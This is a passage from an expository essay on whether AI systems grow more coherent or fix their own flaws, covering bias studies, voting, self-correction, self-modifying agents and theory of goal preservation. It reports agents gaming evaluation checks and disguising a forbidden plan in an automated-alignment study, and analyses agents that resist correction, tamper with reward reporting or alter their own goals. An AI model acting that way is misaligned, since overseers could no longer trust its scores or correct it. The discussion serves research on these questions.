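Mazeika and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about scale in *Utility Engineering* (2025), which examines models' preferences rather than how their errors vary. They elicit a model's preferences between outcomes, then look for a set of utilities that accounts for them. They report that preferences become more coherent as models grow. They also argue that language models have value systems of their own, contrary to the common view that models merely repeat biases in their training data.

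If a model chooses, for example, X over Y in nine of ten trials, Y over Z in nine of ten, and X over Z in all ten, utilities that put X highest and Z lowest fit its choices well. If it instead chooses Z over X in nine of ten trials, its preferences form a cycle. The best fit then gives all three the same utility, which predicts an even split for every pair and matches the choices badly. The quality of the fit therefore measures how coherent the preferences are.

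*Utility Engineering* also examines whether models' preferences have the expected utility property. If a model gives one outcome a utility of 2 and another a utility of 6, a 50% chance of each should have a utility of 4. This property is closer to the coherence in the money-pump arguments than error incoherence is.

But a good fit shows only that a model's choices agree with one another, and the model could have learned an orderly ranking from its training text. The order of the options can also affect a choice. If a model always picks the option it reads first, averaging its choices over both orders of each pair will make it look indifferent between the options, when it has actually ignored their content.

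Preferences can also change with the wording of a choice. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models problems that psychologists had designed for people. In one, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between gaining $500 for certain and an even chance of gaining $1,000. In another, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first case and the gamble in the second, which no utility function over the final amounts can explain.

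Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences like these, and so departed further from expected utility. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A model can rank outcomes without cycles and still treat a gain differently from the same outcome described as a smaller loss. A system checking its own preferences would therefore have to compare its answers across different descriptions of the same choice, as well as across different choices.

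### Human-like biases across models

Questions about beliefs gave the opposite result. Larger and newer models more often gave the rational answer, meaning the one that follows from the rules of probability. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions correctly, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Bini and colleagues also asked models to forecast a series of numbers in which each value depends partly on the one before. Smaller models, like people, overestimated how long the effect of a past value would last, while larger models estimated it more accurately.

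Bini and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from training. More data and computing power help a model identify statistical facts, but developers also train models on people's judgements of their answers, which may teach them human preferences. If so, a human-like preference could persist because training rewards it, even though it violates expected utility. Telling a model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers only modestly more rational.

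More recent models have not simply outgrown these biases. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on 30 management decisions. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the answer, such as an irrelevant number. The models chose from a numbered scale, and Kraishan calculated

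bias score = k × (average answer with the detail − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options and k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. If the irrelevant number moves a model's average from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, and people shift the same way, the score is 0.2.

Kraishan compared reasoning models, which think at length before answering, with similar models that answer directly. The reasoning models were no less biased in any of the four families. On average their answers shifted by 0.031 more, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074, so there may be no real difference. For GPT-5.1, the average shift was 0.299 with thinking turned on and 0.243 with it turned off.

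Only anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial number, moved the models in the same direction as people. For four of the other five biases, all seven models leaned the opposite way. With just five decisions per bias, this reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, where people respond differently to the same facts depending on whether the description stresses gains or losses. The models may have learned to avoid a well-known bias and overcorrected, though the experiment didn't test this. A reversed bias is still a flaw because an irrelevant detail still changes the answer, and it is harder to predict from human psychology. The disappearance of a familiar human bias therefore isn't enough to show that a model has corrected itself.

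Other comparisons have equally mixed results. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covers eight biases in 45 models and more than 2.8 million responses. Kraishan reports that a study of eight biases across a broad range of models found biased answers in 18 to 57 per cent of cases. Two reasoning models in that study resisted framing better than others, but showed no similar improvement on other biases.

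Stereotypes affect larger models less on some problems, but not on all. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) compares Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on puzzles that require matching people to attributes by deduction. The larger model was more accurate on puzzles of every size. Stereotypes influenced it less on the smaller puzzles, but on the larger ones neither model was consistently less biased. As with random errors in Qwen3, the benefit of size was clearest on easier problems.

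Some biases may persist because they have more than one source. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) traces them partly to human errors in the training text and partly to the design of transformers. When a transformer processes a word, it can use earlier words but not later ones, so the order of information can matter regardless of the training data. The survey also reports that biases reduced in one context often return in another. A bias that disappears from one test may therefore still be in the model.

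### Longer tasks

The strongest evidence that models are becoming more consistent in a practical sense comes from the length of the tasks they complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calculates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024.

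A model can't complete a task that takes several hours if it keeps losing track of its goal or making mistakes it doesn't repair. Suppose the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of a task. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete a four-hour task about 6 per cent of the time, and one with a 320-minute horizon about 59 per cent of the time. For this reason, one commenter on RobertM's post found it hard to see how models could be growing less coherent while AI companies competed to extend the models' time horizons.

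In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. In May, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The trend is clear up to that point, but the tests can no longer measure the most capable models precisely.

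A time horizon also doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Suppose one model always completes the same five of ten tasks and fails the other five, while another completes each task in half of its attempts. Both succeed half the time, but the first has an error incoherence of 0 and the second 0.5. METR's results are therefore compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. Models can complete longer and longer tasks while their remaining failures on long tasks are mostly random.

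### Which kind of consistency?

A model could rank outcomes without cycles, shift its estimates towards every irrelevant number it reads, and still finish most of its longer tasks. The studies differ in which of these properties they measured:

| Study | Kind of consistency | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein's survey | How coherent people judge an entity's behaviour to be | Lower |
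| Hägele and colleagues | Whether errors repeat across attempts at the same task | Higher on easy questions, unchanged or lower on the hardest |
| *Utility Engineering* | Whether choices between outcomes fit one set of utilities | Higher |
| Bini and colleagues | Whether answers follow expected utility and the rules of probability | Lower for preferences, higher for beliefs |
| Kraishan | Whether an irrelevant detail leaves the answer unchanged | No reliable difference between reasoning models and others |
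| *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* | Whether stereotypes leave deductions unchanged | Higher in small puzzles, no clear difference in large ones |
| METR | Whether a model can carry a long task through to the end | Higher |

These kinds of consistency also differ in how easily a system could check them itself. It could find random errors by answering the same question several times and comparing the answers. An anchoring bias would affect every attempt the same way, so the system would have to vary the irrelevant number and see whether its answer changed.

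## Can more thinking time or self-repair remove errors?

A system with computing power to spare can answer the same question many times and go with the majority. Extra attempts make it more likely to settle on its usual answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each attempt independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority of 25 attempts will be right about 85 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 attempts about 98 per cent. If each attempt has only a 40 per cent chance, those figures fall to about 15 per cent and 2 per cent.

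This reasoning, known as the Condorcet jury theorem, assumes that attempts fail independently, and attempts by one model usually don't. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting in competition mathematics, gives a formula for what the votes are worth when errors are correlated:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of attempts, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. With ρ at 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, 25 to 3.0, and 1,000 to 3.3. No number of attempts can be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent ones. Instructing the system to use a different strategy for each attempt, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, didn't help in the study.

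Asking different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models on the same legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. When models judge other models' answers, the errors of judges from different companies are about as correlated as those of judges from the same company, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). A second AI's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

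### Fewer errors, but more alike

Thinking before each answer reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on 1,171 problems. Each model answered every problem eight times with thinking mode on and eight times with it off. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem would be identical.

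Suppose a model gets a problem right in three of eight attempts, and the most common answer is chosen by vote. If all five wrong answers are "12", the chance that two wrong answers picked at random match is 1, and "12" wins by five votes to three. If two of the wrong answers are "12" and the other three are all different, that chance is 0.1, and the right answer wins by three votes to two.

Thinking raised the chance in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of problems), typically by about 0.13. But it also reduced the share of problems that a model got right in fewer than half its attempts, from 37 per cent to 14 per cent. Thinking was worthwhile overall, although voting was less able to correct errors on the hard problems that remained.

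Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more random as reasoning gets longer, which seems to contradict Althoubi's result. But they compared longer with shorter reasoning, while Althoubi compared reasoning with none. The studies also measured different things, since Althoubi looked only at whether wrong answers matched each other.

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to the attempts a model was most confident about, using eight models and five sets of problems. None reliably beat counting each attempt as one vote.

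### When longer thinking does harm

On some questions, a model does worse the longer it thinks. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to find such cases. One task mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it thought little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to 85–90 per cent when it thought at length about the version with probabilities. With five such distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent between its shortest and longest attempts.

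Other questions imitated famous puzzles. One described a room where two people probably share a birthday and asked how many rooms there were. The answer was one, but models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its complicated solution.

In a third task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, but the longer Opus 4 thought, the more it mistakenly relied on sleep and stress instead. Showing it a few examples of other students with their real grades largely fixed the problem.

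Gema and colleagues built the tasks to expose failures and found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so these results don't mean that longer thinking usually does harm. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts the point at which thinking becomes harmful at about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of text, for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. A model that stopped at the right point would avoid much of the damage, but it would need to judge how hard the problem was.

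More recent models do much better on difficult tasks when given extra computing. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They allowed most of them ten to a thousand times as many tokens as usual. Scores rose substantially in areas including cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and expert knowledge, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets.

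Some of this improvement came from repeated attempts rather than better reasoning. The models could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and in some runs the software reported whether each answer was correct and stopped when they got one right. In those runs, a model could succeed by retrying until an answer worked. This is useful in practice, but it requires something outside the model that can check the answers.

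### Can a model repair its own answer?

Before reasoning models became common, researchers often asked a model to review its answer and try again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that earlier successes with this method had relied on the answer key. The researchers in those studies had stopped the review as soon as the model was right, so it could never spoil a correct answer. Even random guessing raises a score if the model guesses again only on the questions it got wrong. Without the key, reviewing did harm:

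| Model and test | First answer correct | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Huang and colleagues also had copies of a model debate each other's answers to school maths problems. Debate got 83.0 per cent of the problems right using nine responses in total, while a vote among nine separate responses got 88.2 per cent.

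Those models are now old, but reviewing still has mixed results in newer ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and counted how many answers each review repaired and how many it spoiled. The overall effect is

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

where a is the share of first answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a review repairs 30 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of right ones. A model that starts at 50 per cent gains 12.5 points, but one that starts at 95 per cent loses 3.25, because it has few errors to repair and many right answers to spoil. As a model improves, its reviews must therefore become more careful just to avoid doing harm.

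Reviewing lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on a reading test, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. A small Llama model gained the most in school maths. It corrected 381 wrong answers and changed 44 right ones to wrong, which raised its accuracy from 17 to 43 per cent. Zhang cautions that details such as a limit on reasoning length can affect these measurements.

People are better than models at revising their own answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and five models the same questions, then let them revise their answers without new information. On multiple-choice maths, people improved from 83 to 88 per cent on average, while the models' scores barely changed or fell slightly. When the task was to guess a film reviewer's rating from the review, revising reduced people's errors but increased every model's. Tao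 and colleagues report the same pattern in models from the GPT-5 series.

Their explanation is that revision can't reduce a model's uncertainty about the right answer without outside information. But the people in the experiment had none either, and they improved. Rechecking a sum can reveal a mistake without adding new facts. The experiment is good evidence that these models review their work badly, but it doesn't establish that any system must do so.

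Part of the difficulty is that models tend to correct errors in their own text less often than the same errors in a user's message. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a user's message or at the start of a model's own reply. The "blind spot" is the percentage by which the success rate falls when the error is in the model's reply. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the error is in the user's message, but only 28 per cent of the time when it is in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average for 14 models without a reasoning mode was 64.5 per cent.

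Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent, so the models were often able to correct the error but didn't do so unprompted. Tsui traces this failure to training data. In several common datasets, at least half of the examples contain no words such as "wait" or "however" that typically introduce a correction. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent.

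However, many planted errors are ones a model would never make. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4 to 11 per cent of them. The blind spot therefore accounts for a small share of natural errors. Many of the rest may come from missing knowledge, which a prompt to look again would not supply.

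Developers can train models to review their work better. The method in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) trains a model on its own most useful critiques, then rewards it for reflecting well. This improved the model's accuracy and corrections, though very small models gained little. Such training also risks teaching a model to "correct" steps that were right. Choosing the useful critiques required known correct answers, so the model learned to correct itself with help from an outside check. According to *FoE* (2026), reflection removes only an extremely limited part of the errors, even in models trained by reinforcement learning.

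### What an outside check adds

Unit tests run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. A proof checker checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps. Both can expose an error even when the system that made it is confident in its answer.

With a reliable check, a system that makes repeated attempts needs only one right answer instead of a majority. At a 40 per cent chance per attempt, voting among 25 attempts succeeds about 15 per cent of the time, but at least one of the 25 is almost certain to be right, and the check will find it. Even at a 10 per cent chance per attempt, 25 attempts include a right answer 93 per cent of the time. Shared errors also do less damage, as long as some attempts avoid them. A perfect check on the answers to the Colombian law questions would have raised the group's score from 84.3 to 98.4 per cent.

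Imperfect checks are much less useful on hard problems. Suppose that one attempt in 100 is right, and that a test passes every right answer but also 5 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones will pass, so an answer that passes has only a 17 per cent chance of being right. Making more attempts produces more of both kinds and leaves that chance unchanged, whereas a better test would raise it.

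Many important judgments have no reliable test at the time someone has to make them. An AI might have to advise a government on releasing genetically modified mosquitoes into a forest where nobody has tried it. It could run a simulation, but the simulation would rest on the AI's own assumptions about the forest. It could ask other AI systems, but they might share those assumptions. A small trial would help, though it might not reveal effects that take decades or appear only at full scale. (Some flaws would escape any check at all.)

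### Agents that rewrite their own code

A system that modifies itself also needs a way to check whether each change is an improvement. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most useful changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

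Their system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that gives it instructions and tools. It then repeats a loop:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a change to its code.
3. It makes the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, starting with ten and continuing to more if it does well enough.
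5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Rewriting an agent is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. Keeping weaker agents matters because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. Two of the changes that led to the best agent lowered the score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Progress slowed early when the original agent made all the changes, and the system did worse without the archive.

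Luck doesn't explain these results, although picking the best of many agents can reward it. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, even though the system had never used Polyglot to select it. The agent's software also raised the SWE-bench score of a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent.

Agents improved by learning practical techniques: viewing and editing parts of a file instead of the whole file, making several attempts at a task, and using a language model to choose the best attempt. The underlying model's weights and the rules for running the archive never changed. If the model had a flaw in its reasoning, the agents could only work around it.

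This is real self-improvement, but it doesn't support the prediction that a system will tidy its own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make a system's internal logic increasingly complex and hard to interpret. They also note that if the tests leave out something people care about, such as safety, the system could get worse in that respect with each generation.

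*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, in which agents can also edit the procedure for making modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants to guide the search.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents can also change another model's weights by training it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The human researchers chose these failures because they were widely studied and likely to occur in models that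 people use, and they also chose the tests that measured each one.

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per method, and shared their results. On each test, the score for a method was

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

so an improvement from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further test hidden from the agents.

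The best method for each of the ten failures improved the model's score on the hidden test. The methods also worked on larger models and reduced bad behaviour in almost all of a separate set of simulated conversations. But they didn't eliminate the failures. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the agents closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

The agents' best methods outperformed proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers addressed. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

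The experiment closest to an AI improving its own successor used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on a test of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The training used only about 2,400 examples.

The researchers also found agents trying to exploit weaknesses in the checks in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a test in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 produced a winning method, but Chen and colleagues point out that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

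These results are strong evidence that AI systems can repair known flaws in other AI systems when people supply good tests. They are much weaker evidence that a system can correct itself, because the agents never had to discover what was wrong. Chen and colleagues say their findings may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and they didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

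### How much of the research still needs people?

In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI agents did most of the work between choosing a failure and reporting a result. They searched the literature, proposed methods, wrote the code and trained the models, while another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour for their ideas. Giving an agent one of those ideas to start from didn't improve its results.

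The agents still relied on people for the tests. Chen and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, propose that people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. A new or rare failure may have no test, which would leave the agents with no score to improve.

Harder failures could also slow the agents down. Some may appear only during tasks that last for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes of training. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that AI systems' alignment could improve more slowly than their capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

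## Which flaws would remain even with unlimited computing power?

A system that improves itself uses its current goals and beliefs to decide which changes are improvements. If those goals or beliefs are flawed, the system can compare every possible change, choose the one that scores highest, and still keep the flaw. More computing power makes the comparison more accurate, but the system still scores each change by the same flawed standard.

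In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016), Yudkowsky names the properties that survive in this way. A degree of freedom is a way minds can differ, such as in what they value. It is reflectively consistent if, other things being equal, a system would keep whichever setting it has and build only successors that share it. For example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he foresees that he would then kill people, which he doesn't want now. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about people, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

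Yudkowsky contrasts such properties with three faults that he expects a self-improving AI to fix on its own: trouble understanding general relativity, losing to people at poker, and crashing at the sight of a dolphin picture. These faults get in the way of almost any goal, and the AI can detect their effects. An AI that misunderstands relativity will make wrong predictions about satellite clocks, and a paperclip maker that crashes will lose production. But nothing the paperclip maker measures will contradict its wish for paperclips, and the wish doesn't make it worse at producing them.

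A reflectively consistent property isn't always permanent. Suppose a system accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 100. It would accept a successor with the same standard, but it would also accept one that always maximises expected utility, if it expected that successor to reach 100. The paperclip maker, by contrast, accepts only successors that maximise paperclips.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* applies the same reasoning to moral improvement. An AI will fix whatever it regards as a flaw at the time. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined is more likely to become dangerous than kind. When people do grow kinder through reflection, they settle their inner conflicts using motives they already have. An AI's conflicts might be between much stranger drives, such as one that leads it to inflame a user's psychosis and one that leads it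 to invent facts, and it would settle them using other equally strange drives.

This is a good argument that reflection won't create humane goals from nothing. Whether an AI trained on human writing would start without any humane goals is a separate question about training, though the supplement describes even a few as surprising progress.

### When would a system keep its goals?

Whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied an idealised agent that can rewrite itself at any moment. Each of its actions has two parts: something it does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will use from the next step on. They compared three designs:

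- A hedonistic agent judges each future outcome by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but overlooks the fact that changing itself will change how it acts.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts how its changed self would act.

Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. By typing a certain command, the AI can replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the maximum value of 1. Suppose it now wins 80 per cent of its games, and would win 10 per cent if it stopped caring about winning. Counting a win as 1 and anything else as 0, the three agents would expect these average utilities per game:

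| Agent | If it keeps its goal | If it types the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 | 1 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0.1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, giving everything the maximum value is always an optimal move. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal way of acting makes only changes that preserve its performance as measured by its original goal, such as rewriting itself to run faster. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain, and the later theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

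Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would try to preserve their goals. The analysis by Everitt and colleagues supports this for only one of the three agent designs it considers. They warn that an agent built to maximise its utility at each step, as in reinforcement learning, has an incentive to modify itself.

A realistic agent will still resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they gave it the wrong goal. If they meant its utility function to improve as it learned what people value, it may prefer to stop learning and keep the current version. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess AI tampering with the program that reports who won.

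*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has. Once the chess AI has typed the command, for example, losing a game is no longer a failure by its own standard. This may be correct about what rationality demands. But a realistic agent makes the comparison before it changes, while it still wants to win, and it chooses 0.8 over 0.1. The objection works better against the claim that every rational agent must choose this way.

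### How much evidence does a bad prior need?

Observations can contradict beliefs but not goals. Even so, an agent that updates its probabilities on evidence will want its successors to start from the same prior, or from that prior updated on what it has seen so far. Yudkowsky therefore counts priors among the properties that don't correct themselves. Many bad priors do little lasting harm, though, because evidence multiplies the odds, and enough of it can outweigh a bad starting point.

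Suppose a system gives a true hypothesis a prior probability of 10^-12, or one in a trillion. Each observation it makes is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so each one doubles the odds:

odds after n observations ≈ 10^-12 × 2^n

After 30 observations, the system still gives the hypothesis only a 0.1 per cent chance of being true. After 40, the odds are about even, and after 50 the probability is 99.9 per cent. Even with a prior of 10^-24, the system would need only another 40 observations to reach the same probability. If the prior is exactly zero, however, doubling it leaves it at zero, so the system will reject the hypothesis however much evidence it sees.

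Giving every hypothesis some probability above zero is an obvious precaution, and it is usually enough for an agent that only watches. But an agent that acts also affects which observations it makes, so it may never make the ones that would change its mind.

### A prior that prevents its own correction

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed AIXI, an idealised agent with no limit on its computing power. AIXI gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, usually more to environments with shorter programs. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that even this agent can be stuck with a bad habit. Their construction has three steps:

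1. Take any habit, meaning any rule for acting that a computer could follow.
2. Define a punishing world, which behaves just as the agent would otherwise expect while it follows the habit, but gives it a reward of 0 for ever after its first departure.
3. Give the punishing world 1/ε times as much probability as all the ordinary possibilities together, where ε is a small number.

The agent then keeps to the habit for as long as it expects the habit to yield more than ε. Nothing it observes can change its mind, because the punishing world and the ordinary possibilities predict the same observations until it breaks the habit. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

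Suppose a robot pulls one of two levers each day. It knows that the left lever pays 0.3. The right lever would pay 0.9, but the robot has never pulled it. Let ε be 0.1, so the robot thinks it ten times likelier that pulling the right lever would end all its rewards than that the lever is safe and pays 0.9. Its expected daily rewards are

left lever: 0.3

right lever: (10/11) × 0 + (1/11) × 0.9 ≈ 0.08

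The robot pulls the left lever. The 0.08 already includes the benefit of finding out that the right lever is safe, since the robot could then pull it every day. After 1,000 days it has earned 300 when it could have earned 900, and it still thinks ruin is ten times likelier than safety. Its observations leave those odds unchanged, whereas each observation in the earlier example doubled them. With a faster computer, the robot could calculate the 0.08 to more decimal places, but it would still pull the left lever.

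The robot would find nothing wrong if it checked its own record, because it correctly predicts a reward of 0.3 every day. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI in general learns to predict the value of its own way of acting, though not the value of actions it never takes. A test of overall ability wouldn't expose the problem either. One proposed measure of intelligence is an agent's average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the weights come from its own dogmatic prior, but it can come arbitrarily close to the lowest if they come from a different one.

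A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI fail in problems without the two levers. For example, it can make AIXI guess only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, when tossing a coin would get about half of them right. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

These theorems prove that such priors exist, but not that a real system is likely to have one. Leike and Hutter regard their examples as unnatural, but report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. The trap also requires a threat of permanent ruin. An agent does learn to act as well as possible if it considers only environments where it can always recover from a mistake, and looks further and further ahead. Avoiding an untested action can also be sensible. Someone who has never touched the live rail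 of an underground railway has the same kind of evidence as the robot, and is right not to touch it.

### Would forced exploration help?

Designers can make an agent try actions that look bad to it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as one method. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. If the robot picks a new hypothesis every day, it has a 1 in 11 chance each day of assuming that the right lever is safe. Within 20 days, it has an 85 per cent chance of pulling the lever and discovering the higher reward.

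But if the right lever really did end all rewards, the robot would have the same 85 per cent chance of losing them. Leike and Hutter argue more generally that an agent that explores enough to guarantee good long-run results must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Self-modification makes exploration a less reliable remedy. The robot estimates that it gives up about 0.22 in average daily reward each time it tries the right lever. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent may therefore modify itself to stop exploring. The robot would regard its exploration as the flaw and remove it, leaving the dogmatic prior in place.

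### Which decision theory would it choose?

An agent with good goals and accurate beliefs still needs a way to work out what would follow from each action. An agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action would cause. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes. Omega, an alien who is excellent at predicting people, offers someone two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the person would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. Omega has already made the prediction and left.

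A CDT agent takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is in box B, and box A adds $1,000 either way. But if Omega's predictions are right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only box B leave with $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for people who take both. Philosophers have argued about the problem for decades, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) continues the debate.

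Some critics of CDT recommend logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure has an effect, including in Omega's prediction. Such an agent takes only box B. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) defends a version of this theory.

If CDT is a flaw, a CDT agent able to modify itself might be expected to correct it, and in part it would. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an agent that is about to meet an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent's decision depends on when it has the chance to change:

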